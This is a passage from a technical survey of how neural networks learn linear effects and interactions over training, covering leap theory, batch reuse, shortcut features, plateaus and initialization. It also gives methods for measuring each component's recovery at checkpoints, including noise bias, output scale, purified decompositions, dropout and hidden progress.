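To test the conjecture, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 300 units on 100 fair ±1 inputs. The target had four terms: x₁ and the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 inputs. They trained both layers together with a constant step size. The network learned x₁ in roughly d steps, the terms of degree 5 and 9 in about d³ steps each, and the term of degree 14 in about d⁴ steps. The test error stayed flat between these points.

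The three later terms add 4, 4 and 5 new inputs, so the powers of d match the leap rather than the degree. With a fixed kernel, the term of degree 9 would take about d⁴ times as long to learn as the term of degree 5. But the target contained no pairwise interaction, so we can't use this simulation to measure how much later a network learns a pairwise interaction than a linear effect.

In another of their experiments, adding a linear effect helped a network learn a curved one faster. They trained a five-layer network on 500 Gaussian inputs. The loss got stuck on a plateau when the target was x₁³ − 3x₁, which has leap 3. Adding x₁ to the target lowered the leap to 1, and the plateau disappeared.

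The theorem is much narrower than the conjecture. It covers only Gaussian inputs and networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. Training must update the first layer alone, with a projection that keeps the weights bounded, and then the second layer alone. Each term of the target must contain all the inputs of the previous term and at least two more, counting repeats. This last condition excludes every target with a linear effect, so the theorem does not compare linear effects with pairwise interactions.

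Abbe and colleagues report that they proved, in an earlier paper from 2022, that very wide networks learn almost all leap-1 targets in a number of steps proportional to d, and cannot learn targets with a larger leap that quickly. A pair with no linear effects to guide the network therefore takes longer to learn than a linear effect, but only by a power of log d if the conjecture is right.

The theorem also gives slower times for small leaps than the conjecture, because it uses one step size for the whole run and the largest leap forces that step size to be small. If the largest leap is 4, a term that adds two inputs takes about d² steps instead of the expected d. Abbe and colleagues recover the d steps by changing the step size during training, but only when the leaps increase from one term to the next. A constant step size was enough in their simulation, but they have no proof of why.

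Some targets take longer to learn than their leap suggests because of symmetry. In x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, the linear effects raise the weights on all three inputs equally, and the network needs many more steps to make those weights differ. With Gaussian inputs, the choice of axes also matters. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has leap 1, but in the rotated coordinates u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 it becomes √2u + (u² − v²)/2. Here v appears only as a square, so the leap is 2. A fully connected network with random weights has no preferred axes, and Abbe and colleagues argue that the larger leap, 2, applies.

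After finding the inputs, a network must also fit the terms that contain them. On x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with 50 Gaussian inputs, a network with one hidden layer quickly aligned its weights with the three inputs but struggled to fit the separate terms, while a five-layer network fitted them better and faster. The leap predicts when the first layer finds an input, but half-times depend on how well the network has fitted each term, so they could follow a different order.

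*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) independently supports the power of d. It studies a general class of learners that change their first layer only in response to noisy gradients. To find an unknown product of k of the d inputs, such a learner needs the number of fresh examples times its effective width (roughly, the number of different hidden units) to be about d^(k−1), up to logarithms. For a narrow network, this matches the number of examples that Abbe and colleagues give. The result also suggests that a wider network with more varied units could find a product from fewer examples.

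### What the leap predicts for linear effects and pairs

In x₁ + x₂x₃, finding x₁ and finding the pair x₂, x₃ each take about d steps, up to logarithmic factors. Both terms share the same step size within one run, so the heuristic above predicts that the pair takes longer than the linear effect by a factor of about ½ ln d, which is 2.3 for 100 inputs and 4.6 for 10,000. The corresponding factors in the fixed-kernel example were 50 and 5,000. The heuristic drops constants that depend on the activation, so the exact numbers mean little, but the factor grows only logarithmically with d when the network learns its features and in proportion to d when the kernel is fixed. A large gap that widens in proportion to the number of inputs would therefore suggest that the features had stayed nearly fixed.

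The two theories also disagree about the order of higher terms. Suppose a network has learned x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and the target also contains x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇. The leap conjecture predicts that the network will learn x₁x₂x₃x₄ first, in about d steps, because that term adds only one new input. Learning x₅x₆x₇, which adds three, should take about d² steps, or 100 times as long with 100 inputs. A fixed kernel would learn x₅x₆x₇ first, because it has degree 3 rather than 4. "Low degree first" is therefore only a rough summary of the leap conjecture.

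### Reusing examples

Most practical training uses each example many times, while online SGD uses each only once. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that reuse could lower the number of examples only to about d^max(leap/2, 1). Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) disproved this in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, showing that two gradient steps on the same batch are enough to find the relevant directions of many targets with a high leap, and that the batch only needs to grow in proportion to d.

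The first gradient step makes the weights depend on each example's label. When training reuses an example, the signals inside the hidden units already depend on its label, so the second gradient includes correlations between the inputs and transformed labels such as y³. For example, if y = x³ − 3x for a standard Gaussian input x, the average of yx is 0, so the first gradient has no linear signal, but the average of y³x is 324.

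In simulations of this target with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples, gradient descent found the right direction in two steps when it reused its batch, but learned nothing when it used fresh batches.

Reuse doesn't help with a pure interaction. If y = x₁x₂, changing the signs of both inputs leaves y the same, so the product of x₁ and any function of y averages to zero. The same argument works for x₁x₂x₃, where we can flip the signs of any two inputs. Dandi and colleagues prove that when every relevant direction of a target is hidden in this way, no fixed number of gradient steps will find any of them as d grows, even with reuse. Their proof doesn't rule out finding them when the number of steps grows slowly with d, and a pair should need no more than that. So reuse can help a network learn some curved main effects earlier without doing the same for interactions, and the order of learning may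 depend on which of the two the target contains.

*Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) reports that reusing examples lowers the number needed to learn targets that depend on a single direction. For targets that depend on a few directions, *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) reports that networks can learn typical ones from close to the fewest examples any method could use. *The Generative Leap* (2025) proposes a successor to the leap for such targets. The leap is thus a theory of online SGD, and its step counts shouldn't be applied to training for many passes on a small dataset.

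### When a linear shortcut competes with an interaction

In all these results the components of the target are independent, so learning one never makes another unnecessary. It can when a linear effect and an interaction predict the same label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses this case for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, training both layers together with online SGD and no technical modifications.

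The label in the model is y = −x₁x₂, the XOR of two fair ±1 inputs. A third input, x₃, agrees with the label on a fraction 1 − λ of the examples (the majority group) and disagrees on the remaining fraction λ (the minority group). The other d − 3 inputs are random. XOR has no linear part, so the best linear rule uses the shortcut x₃ alone and is wrong on exactly the minority examples.

Training goes through three phases. In the first, very short phase, each unit's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The weights on x₃ and the weights for XOR then both grow exponentially, but x₃ gives a direct push about √d times as large, the same advantage that a linear effect has over a pair in the first gradient. After about log log d/η steps, where η is the learning rate, the network's prediction on nearly every input is x₃.

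The third phase takes up most of the training. Under the logistic loss, an example has less influence on the weights as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. The shortcut already gives confident, correct answers on the majority group, so those examples stop pushing the network towards XOR. The minority examples still do, but there are too few of them to make up for the majority.

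The theorem describes the network after about log d/η steps, which is long enough to learn XOR if there is no shortcut. With high probability, accuracy is then close to 100% on the majority group and close to 0% on the minority group. For large d, both differ from these values by less than a power of 1/d. The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority group must shrink towards zero as d grows.

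The head start is small, roughly log log d compared with log d, which fits the leap prediction of at most a logarithmic gap. It has a lasting effect because the shortcut removes most of the gradient needed to learn XOR. In this setting, if a network hasn't learned the interaction by some checkpoint, that doesn't mean the interaction would have been slow to learn on its own. The theorem covers training only up to a particular time, so it doesn't establish that the network relies on the shortcut permanently.

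LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the network can eventually learn the interaction when the correlation is weaker. The weights on x₃ stop growing once the network's confidence reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), the correct log-odds given x₃ alone. If they grow past that point, the minority examples push them back down. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, several units picked up the XOR signal around step 500. Accuracy on the minority group eventually became perfect, although a separate set of units kept the shortcut.

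They also proved a result for an idealised model with a single unit. The XOR weight grows at the rate R = 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ) and eventually overtakes the shortcut weight. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, it overtakes after a training time (the number of steps multiplied by η) of about 18 when λ = 0.1, 84 when λ = 0.01 and 570 when λ = 0.001. So a shortcut that is right 99.9% of the time delays the interaction about 30 times as long as one that is right 90% of the time. No one has yet proved this for a full network with a constant λ.

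### Plateaus and the number of units

Flat stretches like those in the simulation by Abbe and colleagues are common in training. Each occurs near a saddle point, a set of weights where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) explain where these saddle points come from without referring to degree.

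A wide network can compute the same function as a narrower one, for instance when two of its units have identical weights or one unit's weights are all zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the narrow network has zero gradient, the corresponding wide network does too. They also prove that two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a wide network that starts out equivalent to a narrow one remains so. Real networks start only close to such a state. They behave like a one-unit network until they reach the best fit one unit can achieve, stay on a plateau, and then begin to behave like a two-unit network. The units can be hidden neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads.

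For this to happen, something has to make one unit or direction grow well before the others. Zhang and colleagues identify two causes.

Linear networks learn in stages because some directions in the data correlate more strongly with the output than others. The weight on each direction grows exponentially at a rate set by that correlation. If the strongest direction has twice the correlation of the next one and both weights start at 0.0001, the second weight is still at about 0.01 when the first reaches 1. When all the correlations are equal, the network learns every direction at once, without intermediate plateaus.

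In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, random initialization causes the plateaus. A simple model of a unit's growth is dv/dt = v², in which larger units grow disproportionately fast. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at 0.08. As predicted, simulations showed that making the correlations equal doesn't remove the plateaus, but widening the network shortens them because the largest initial weights are then closer together. Since the random initial weights determine which unit grows first, such a network could learn two equally strong interactions in a different order from one random seed to the next.

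In this theory, a function is "simple" if a few units are enough to compute it, whether or not it is linear. A quadratic unit that computes (x₁ + x₂)² outputs 2 + 2x₁x₂ on ±1 inputs, so a quadratic network can learn a pure pairwise interaction in its first stage. A linear network can also go through several plateaus without ever computing an interaction.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved a similar result for a close approximation of ReLU units in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. When the weights start very small, the units that come to dominate the network all point in a few directions, and the number of these directions doesn't depend on the width. They are the unit vectors v at which the average of y·max(0, v·x) is largest in absolute value. For y = x₁x₂, this average is 0.35 when v points along the diagonal (1, 1), and 0 when v points along either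 axis. The dominant units therefore point along the four diagonals, and together they compute the interaction. The network is simple in that it has only four kinds of units, but it never goes through a linear stage that explains the labels, because no linear function can explain them.

The same calculation shows how the size of an interaction can change the order of learning. Their theorem is about classification, but with squared error and an output near zero the early gradient has the same form. For y = x₁ + c·x₂x₃, a unit pointing along x₁ scores 0.5, whatever c is. The best unit that also uses x₂ and x₃ scores 0.43 if c = 1 and 0.71 if c = 2. The two units score the same at c = 4/3, so if the interaction's coefficient is more than a third larger than the linear effect's, the first units to grow will capture the interaction. With fixed features and squared error, by contrast, the coefficients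 do not affect half-times.

### How the initial weights change the gap

With other activations, small initial weights do produce a linear first stage. The tanh function is nearly a straight line close to zero, so a tanh network with tiny weights is nearly linear in its inputs. ReLU has a kink at zero however small the weights are, so the units in the XOR example can be nonlinear from the start.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) analyzes how deep networks with smooth activations such as tanh learn sums of smooth functions that each depend on one direction of the input. When the network leaves its first plateau, its output grows along a single linear direction, given by the averages of y·xᵢ. For independent ±1 inputs, these averages equal the coefficients of the linear effects. This result is the strongest theoretical support so far for the claim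 that deep networks learn linear effects first, but it depends on the activation and on a small initialization. It also does not cover targets without linear effects, for which all the averages are zero.

That first plateau lasts longer when more of the early layers start small. Let Γ be the length of the vector of averages and ε the initial scale of those layers. Rawal and DeWeese find that the plateau lasts for a time of order 1/Γ with one small layer, ln(1/ε)/Γ with two, and 1/(Γε^(r−2)) with r ≥ 3. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.01 gives about 4.6/Γ for two layers, 100/Γ for three and 10,000/Γ for four, so even linear effects can be slow to appear in a deep network with a small initialization.

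The prediction that linear effects and pairs are learned at nearly the same speed can also fail when the initialization is small. The heuristic behind that prediction keeps the output weights fixed while the first layer learns. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, let both layers grow from small values. They replace the network with a few numbers, where aᵢ is the strength of the first-layer weights on relevant input i and b is the output weight of each term. The network's coefficient on a linear effect is proportional to a₁b, and its coefficient on a pair is proportional to a₁a₂b. The pair's coefficient takes longer to grow because it is a product of three small numbers instead of two.

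If a starts at a₀ and b at zero, the learning times for targets with a coefficient of 1 are approximately

linear effect: (1/q₁)·ln(2/(a₀√q₁)), pair: π/(2q₂a₀),

where q₁ and q₂ are the square roots of the kernel eigenvalues of the two terms. The time for a linear effect depends only on the logarithm of a₀, while the time for a pair is proportional to 1/a₀.

With 100 Gaussian inputs of variance 0.01 each, a₀ = 0.1, and an activation that gives q₁ = 0.1 and q₂ = 0.01, the network learns the linear effect in a time of about 41 and the pair in about 1,570, 38 times as long. Halving a₀ lengthens the first time by 17% and doubles the second, so the ratio rises to 65. In this model the gap is as large as in the fixed-kernel example, even though the network learns its features. The prediction of at most a logarithmic gap therefore applies to one kind of training, and readers can compare an experiment's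 result with the theory only if they know the initialization.

The square roots also agree with the training times that Karkada and colleagues measured. In the model, main effects have a small advantage that they lack in fixed-feature theory. A curved main effect such as x₁² − 1, scaled to unit variance, takes 1/√2 as long to learn as a pair whose inputs have the same variance.

Turnbull and colleagues checked these equations against trained networks with one hidden layer, but didn't derive them rigorously from a real network. The predicted times, including the factor of √2, matched well across many linear and quadratic targets. The equations also roughly reproduced the steps in the loss for staircase targets with up to three terms. They work less well when individual units specialise strongly, because the model treats all units as interchangeable.

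Larger initial weights shorten the plateaus. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, networks with intermediate-sized initial weights had less distinct plateaus but still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. Networks with large random initial weights start far from any state in which they act like a narrow network, and they generally learn smoothly. Learning can also be smooth when the initial weights are small. Zhang and colleagues expect this for tanh networks in general, because the first stage of learning does not lead them towards a one-unit saddle point. There are also no intermediate stages if a single unit can fit the whole target, as in a linear network with one output.

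Smooth learning can still have an order, as it does with a fixed kernel, where the loss falls without any plateau.

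## How to measure linear and interaction parts at a checkpoint

An experimenter can't determine the learning order from the loss curve alone, whether or not it has plateaus, and so has to measure the linear and interaction parts separately at each checkpoint.

### The procedure for a known target

The measurement below is for independent, fair ±1 inputs and a target the experimenter has chosen, such as x₁ + x₂x₃.

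1. Draw 10,000 fresh inputs and record the network's output on each, using the same inputs at every checkpoint.
2. For each component, multiply the output by the component's basis function (here x₁ or x₂x₃) and average over the inputs. This estimates the network's coefficient a(t) at step t.
3. Compute the recovery as (a(t) − a(0))/(c − a(0)), where c is the target's coefficient and a(0) is the coefficient before training.
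4. Plot recovery against the training step and read off each component's half-time.

The inputs must be ones the network was not trained on, because a network that has memorised its training labels matches the target on every training example. Averaging over those examples would make every component appear fully recovered, even if the network predicted new examples no better than a linear fit.

Subtracting a(0) matters because an untrained network already computes some function. For example, *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) reports that in TurboAE, a neural network that learns an error-correcting code, the largest Walsh coefficients at initialization almost always belonged to single bits, and higher-degree terms became dominant during training. Without the subtraction, those initial single-bit coefficients would look like very early learning of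 linear effects. The corrected formula also agrees with the fixed-kernel theory, where it equals 1 − e^(−λt) whatever the starting value. It becomes unstable if a(0) is close to c, which an experimenter can avoid by initializing the network to output zero, as Hu and colleagues did.

For other independent inputs, only the basis functions change. With standard normal inputs, Abbe and colleagues use Hermite polynomials, in which x₁ is the linear effect, x₁² − 1 is the first curved main effect and x₁x₂ is a pairwise interaction.

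With few inputs, one can compute every coefficient exactly instead of sampling. In *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*, Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023) trained five-layer networks on ten binary inputs and computed all 1,024 Walsh coefficients after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Each target had five terms, one of each degree from 1 to 5, all with the same coefficient. Over 125 runs with 200 training examples each, the networks learned the low-degree terms earlier on average and never learned the high-degree ones.

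Equal coefficients make this a fair comparison of degrees. But the failure at high degrees may only be due to a shortage of data. Ten inputs have 386 products of degree four or less, and 200 examples can't determine that many coefficients.

Gorji and colleagues also found that the networks learned low-degree terms that were not in the target. Measuring only the five target terms would have missed them. Computing every coefficient takes 2ⁿ evaluations for n inputs, which Gorji and colleagues consider intractable at every training step for more than 20 inputs. With 20 inputs, each checkpoint takes about a million evaluations, which is manageable for a few dozen checkpoints.

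Half-times should be computed separately for each run. Suppose an interaction appears suddenly at step 100 in half of the runs and at step 1,000 in the other half. The averaged curve then stays at 50% for 900 steps, although no network was half-way for that long. If a component never reaches one half in some runs, it is better to report those runs as "not reached by the last step" than to leave them out of the average, which would make the component seem to be learned faster than it is.

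### Recovery and composition

Many studies instead report the composition of the network's function, which is the share of its variance that comes from each component. Composition and recovery can differ widely. For example, if the target is 3x₁ + x₂x₃ and a network has learned half of each term, it computes 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂x₃. The two terms have variances of 2.25 and 0.25, so the function is 90% linear even though the network has learned both terms to the same extent.

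Composition can even be misleading about which part the network has learned more fully. If the target is 3x₁ + x₂x₃ and the network has recovered 30% of the linear effect and 80% of the interaction, it computes 0.9x₁ + 0.8x₂x₃, which is still 56% linear.

The target itself is 90% linear, which is the baseline for the network's linear share. When a target has one linear effect and one interaction, the network has learned a larger fraction of the linear effect than of the interaction only if its linear share exceeds the target's. A finding that a network is "mostly linear early in training" therefore means little unless we also know how linear the target is. Comparisons between image classifiers and linear classifiers have this weakness, because nobody knows the true coefficients for images.

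If the target is unknown, we can use the fully trained network as the reference. Every component then reaches 100% by construction. This can show the order in which the network learned the components, but any interaction it never learned will be missing from the measurement.

### Sampling noise looks like interaction

With 10,000 inputs and an output variance of 1, each estimated coefficient has a standard error of about 0.01. This is precise enough to measure a few known components, but not to estimate the total pairwise variance by summing the squared coefficients of all pairs.

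Squared noise is always positive, so it accumulates when the squared estimates are summed. A pair with a true coefficient of zero has an expected squared estimate of 1/10,000, and 100 inputs have 4,950 pairs, so the sum contains about 0.5 of spurious variance. The 100 linear effects add only about 0.01. A network that computes exactly x₁ would therefore appear to be about one third pairwise interaction. The 161,700 triples would add a spurious variance of about 16 to a function whose total variance is 1.

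Splitting the sample removes this bias. We estimate each coefficient once from the first 5,000 inputs and once from the other 5,000, and multiply the two estimates instead of squaring one. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their product averages to zero and the expected result is the true squared coefficient. For the network that computes x₁, the estimated pairwise variance is 0 on average, with a standard error of about 0.014. Some estimates will be slightly negative, and rounding those up to zero would bring back part of the bias.

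Among 4,950 pairs with no true interaction, the largest estimate will typically be close to 0.04 by chance. A pair chosen because its estimate is the largest therefore needs a second estimate from new inputs.

### The scale of the output

A classifier usually computes log-odds, which a logistic function turns into a probability between 0 and 1. An interaction can exist on one of these scales but not the other.

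Let u₁ and u₂ be fair bits with values 0 and 1, and let the network's log-odds be −4 + 2u₁ + 2u₂. The log-odds have no interaction, because switching on u₂ adds 2 whether u₁ is on or off. The corresponding probabilities are 0.02 with both bits off, 0.12 with one bit on and 0.50 with both on. Switching on u₂ therefore raises the probability by 0.10 if u₁ is off and by 0.38 if u₁ is on. The difference between these two effects, 0.28, is the interaction on the probability scale.

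Such interactions can appear during training without any new structure in the network, for example if training only multiplies the log-odds by a growing factor s.

| Factor s | Interaction in log-odds | Interaction in probability | Interaction's share of variance in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | below 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 2% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 14% |
| very large | 0 | 0.50 | 33% |

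An experimenter who measured probabilities would see a network that starts out additive and later develops an interaction, which is the pattern being tested for. This error is likely in practice because log-odds tend to grow during training under the usual classification loss. The last row also applies to hard yes-or-no predictions, because they depend only on whether the log-odds exceed the threshold.

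Lengerich and colleagues discuss the same problem in their paper on purifying interaction effects, using the product x₁x₂ with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The interaction makes up one seventh of the product's variance. The product's logarithm is log x₁ + log x₂, which has no interaction.

Neither scale is correct in general, but log-odds are the safer default for studying learning order, because a change in the model's confidence alone cannot create an interaction on that scale. If x₁ and x₂x₃ determine the label with certainty, however, the ideal log-odds are infinite, so there are no finite coefficients to recover. Drawing each label at random, with log-odds of x₁ + x₂x₃, gives both components finite coefficients. A regression task with squared error also avoids the issue.

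### When the inputs are correlated

Averaging the output times a basis function works only if the basis functions are uncorrelated. In the shortcut example, x₁ agrees with x₂x₃ on 90% of examples. If a network computes only x₁, its output times x₂x₃ averages 0.8. By the procedure above, it would seem to have recovered 80% of an interaction that it doesn't compute.

Here a joint regression of the output on x₁ and x₂x₃ gives the right coefficients, 1 and 0. The experimenter can also evaluate the network on new inputs in which x₁ is independent of x₂ and x₃. This evaluation is safe for three binary inputs because all eight combinations occur in training. For real data, making the inputs independent can create combinations that never occur, such as a very tall person with a very low weight, and the network's output on those may be arbitrary.

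Regression can't always separate main effects from interactions, because when inputs are correlated, the division depends partly on how the two are defined. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs, x₁x₂ is a pure interaction. If their correlation is 0.5, the best sum of separate functions of x₁ and x₂ explains 64% of the variance of x₁x₂. At a correlation of 0.9, it explains 99%. These main effects are curved, and x₁x₂ still has no linear effect.

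The generalized or "purified" decomposition requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its inputs, so anything a main effect could explain counts as a main effect. This decomposition is unique for a given data distribution, provided the distribution rules out exact dependence between inputs.

Lengerich and colleagues compute this decomposition by subtracting averages from one table and adding them to another. For the AND of two fair bits, for example, the interaction table initially holds the four outputs, with one row for each value of u₁.

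- The row averages are 0 and ½. Moving them into the main effect of u₁ leaves the rows (0, 0) and (−½, ½).
- The column averages are now −¼ and ¼. Moving them into the main effect of u₂ leaves (¼, −¼) and (−¼, ¼).

Every row and column now averages to zero, so what remains is the pure interaction. The average of each main effect then moves into the constant. If some combinations are more common than others, the averages are weighted accordingly, and the procedure must alternate between rows and columns until nothing is left to move. For interactions among three or more features, it starts with those involving the most features and works down.

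The weights come from the data distribution, which an experimenter has to estimate or choose. When Lengerich and colleagues trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, the strength of the model's main effects varied considerably with the distribution they used for purification. A study of learning order should therefore use the same distribution at every checkpoint. Even then, the variances of the components may not add up to the total variance.

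### Decomposing an unknown function with trees

For most real tasks, nobody knows which basis functions to use. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, fitted boosted decision trees to the network's outputs instead. A decision tree predicts a number through a series of tests, each on a single input. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. A tree with at most k tests on any path can combine at most k inputs.

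They first fitted trees of depth 1, which can represent only main effects. They then fitted depth-2 trees to the residuals, and depth-3 trees to the residuals from that stage. The variance that each stage explains estimates the total effect of that order. Depth-1 trees don't distinguish linear from curved main effects, so a test of "linear first" needs an ordinary linear regression before the first stage.

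To check the method, Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on products of one, two or three of five inputs, so a perfect decomposition would assign all the variance to a single order. With only 100 samples of the network's output, the shallow trees underfitted and the method overestimated high-order interactions. It became more accurate with 1,000 samples and again with 10,000, and it never overestimated low orders.

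This is reassuring for anyone who finds an early linear phase, since the error is in the opposite direction. But the check covered only five inputs. Trees are grown one split at a time, and for a pure interaction such as x₁x₂ no first split reduces the prediction error. A tree will often split on x₁ or x₂ first by chance when there are five inputs, but rarely when there are 100, so the method might miss the interaction in that case.

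Lengerich and colleagues applied the method across epochs to networks with 25 inputs and concluded that networks tend to learn simple functions earlier. They used three targets, described as having only main effects, only pairwise effects and only three-way effects. The second target was sin(x₀)·cos(x₁), with inputs between −1 and 1. Over that range cos(x₁) never falls below 0.54 and averages 0.84, so the target has a main effect of 0.84·sin(x₀), which accounts for 97% of its variance. For the same reason, pairwise effects account for 97% of the variance of the three-way target, sin(x₀)·cos(x₁)·x₂. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a learning order, because a network that showed a strong main effect early on the second target was mostly learning the target itself. Decomposing the targets before training would have exposed this problem.

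### How dropout suppresses interactions

That paper is mainly about dropout, a common technique that sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. If dropout removes each input with probability p, a product of k inputs is kept only when all k inputs are kept, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.5, the average signal falls to 50% for a single input, 25% for a pair and 12.5% for a product of three.

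Lengerich and colleagues prove that the gradients shrink by the same factors, so dropout acts like a lower learning rate for higher-order interactions. More data or longer training doesn't remove this bias. Dropout inside the network has a similar effect, but there k is the number of hidden units that interact, which may differ from the number of inputs.

In one experiment, they trained networks on 1,500 examples with pure-noise labels, so every effect the networks learned was spurious. Both kinds of dropout reduced these effects, especially the high-order ones. In another, they added to a text dataset a class that depended jointly on k new inputs. The best dropout rate was 0.375 with one new input, 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three, as one would expect if dropout makes real interactions harder to learn. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, had only a modest effect on interactions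 before it made training unstable.

Dropout alone can delay interactions relative to linear effects, so if a network trained with dropout learns x₁ before x₂x₃, dropout may be the cause.

### Newer decomposition tools

Several newer methods replace the trees with neural networks. *Neural-ANOVA* (Limmer, Udluft and Otte, 2024) trains a network so that its mixed derivative with respect to all inputs fits the data. The averages in the ANOVA formula are integrals, which the method then computes exactly from the network's values at the corners of the input range. With five inputs, this takes 32 evaluations, compared with at least 10,000 for a standard numerical method.

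On a test function with three inputs and a known decomposition, the estimated shares were 0.305, 0.439 and 0.256, while the true values were 0.314, 0.442 and 0.244. The method works for up to about ten inputs. It can't decompose an existing checkpoint directly because it needs a specially trained network, so an experimenter would have to train a second network to imitate each checkpoint.

Additive networks use a separate small network for every component. *SCAN* (2026) notes that earlier designs had to stop at main effects or pairs because the number of candidate components grows quickly with interaction order. In one comparison in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025), adding third-order interactions to the older designs would have required 19,600 more networks, one for each triple of the 50 inputs. Both papers propose models that search for the important high-order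 components during training. On the benchmark dataset MADELON, the Bayesian model identified a fourth-order interaction as the most important component.

All of these imitators learn by gradient-based training or a similar search, so they too may learn some effects before others. An imitator that learns main effects first and stops too early would make every checkpoint look simpler than it is. The experimenter should check how much of the variance in the checkpoint's outputs the imitator leaves unexplained.

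*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) works directly on the trained network. It sets all inputs except one to a baseline value such as zero, records the activations of the last hidden layer, and uses them to derive the part of the prediction that only this input can account for. The result is one function per input plus a remainder for all interactions together. On a synthetic task with known functions, it reproduced them with a score of 0.989 out of 1, slightly better than two established methods.

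However, using a baseline can give a different split from functional ANOVA. A single ReLU unit max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1) computes the AND of two bits. It outputs zero when only one input is active, so with a baseline of zero, all of AND would go into the remainder, although linear effects account for two thirds of its variance.

An older approach uses the network's weights rather than its outputs. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) ranks interactions by the strength of the connecting paths, since inputs can interact only if they reach a common hidden unit. Shared paths are necessary but not sufficient for an interaction. In a tanh network with tiny weights, every hidden unit receives all inputs, yet the output is almost linear. The method is therefore a poor fit for early checkpoints, where the question is whether the network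 uses its nonlinearity yet.

### Progress that the loss does not show

The loss can stay flat while a network makes substantial progress toward learning an interaction. The clearest evidence comes from Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), who trained networks on sparse parity in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The inputs are n independent, fair ±1 variables, and the label is the product of k of them, so the target is a single pure interaction. The network has to find out which k inputs matter.

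In nearly all of the networks tested, which included ordinary ReLU networks, transformers and single neurons with unusual activations, loss and accuracy barely changed for most of training and then improved suddenly. None of a million trials succeeded very early, as some should have if SGD were searching at random for the right inputs. Runs from the same initial weights also had similar loss curves despite different random batches, while runs from different initial weights had very different curves. Repeated measurements of half-times should therefore vary the initial weights and not just the order of the data.

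The weights on the relevant inputs grew steadily during the plateau, but the loss did not visibly improve until they were larger than all the irrelevant weights.

A simplified version of their analysis explains the delay. Let the network's output be w³·x₁x₂x₃, where w is the weight on each of the three relevant inputs. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the product of the other two, so w grows at the rate w². If w starts at 0.1, it takes the following values.

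| Time | Weight w | Recovery w³ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8% | 0.984 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.766 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 100% | 0 |

By time 5 the weight has doubled, but the error has fallen by only 1.4%, which the noise of a real training curve could easily hide. Barak and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealised network. When k is at least 3, the network's error rate is at least 49% for almost all of the time before convergence, and the fraction of time this holds approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows.

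Recovery is more sensitive than the loss, since it has already risen eightfold by time 5. It would still look flat on an ordinary axis, so it helps to plot it on a logarithmic axis as well. An interaction can have a late half-time even if the network starts learning it early. In this example, the interaction reaches one half only at time 8.7, but its weights have been growing since time 0. Showing that a network reaches half of an interaction later than half of a linear effect therefore doesn't show that it starts on interactions only after finishing the linear effects.

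Barak and colleagues suggest two measures of hidden progress. The first is the largest change in any first-layer weight since initialization. Random noise moves a weight in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, while a consistent gradient moves it in proportion to the number of steps. After enough steps, the largest change is therefore in a relevant weight. The second measure is the gap between the largest gradient on a relevant input and the largest on an irrelevant one. In a network with a single sine-activated neuron, this gap was positive from the start and grew during training.

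*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also splits each weight update into parts that belong to interactions of different orders. It defines interactions by masking parts of the input, as does *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026), which tracks interaction strength across epochs.

Plateaus also depend on the activation. When Barak and colleagues used networks with 1,000 hidden units and a polynomial activation, the error fell steadily from the start, especially with large batches. ReLU networks had a plateau at every batch size.

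Hidden progress can also occur after a network fits its training data. With small training sets and weight decay, some networks reached zero training error long before they could predict new examples, a pattern known as grokking. Judged by training loss alone, these networks would seem to have finished learning while their recovery on fresh inputs was still close to zero.

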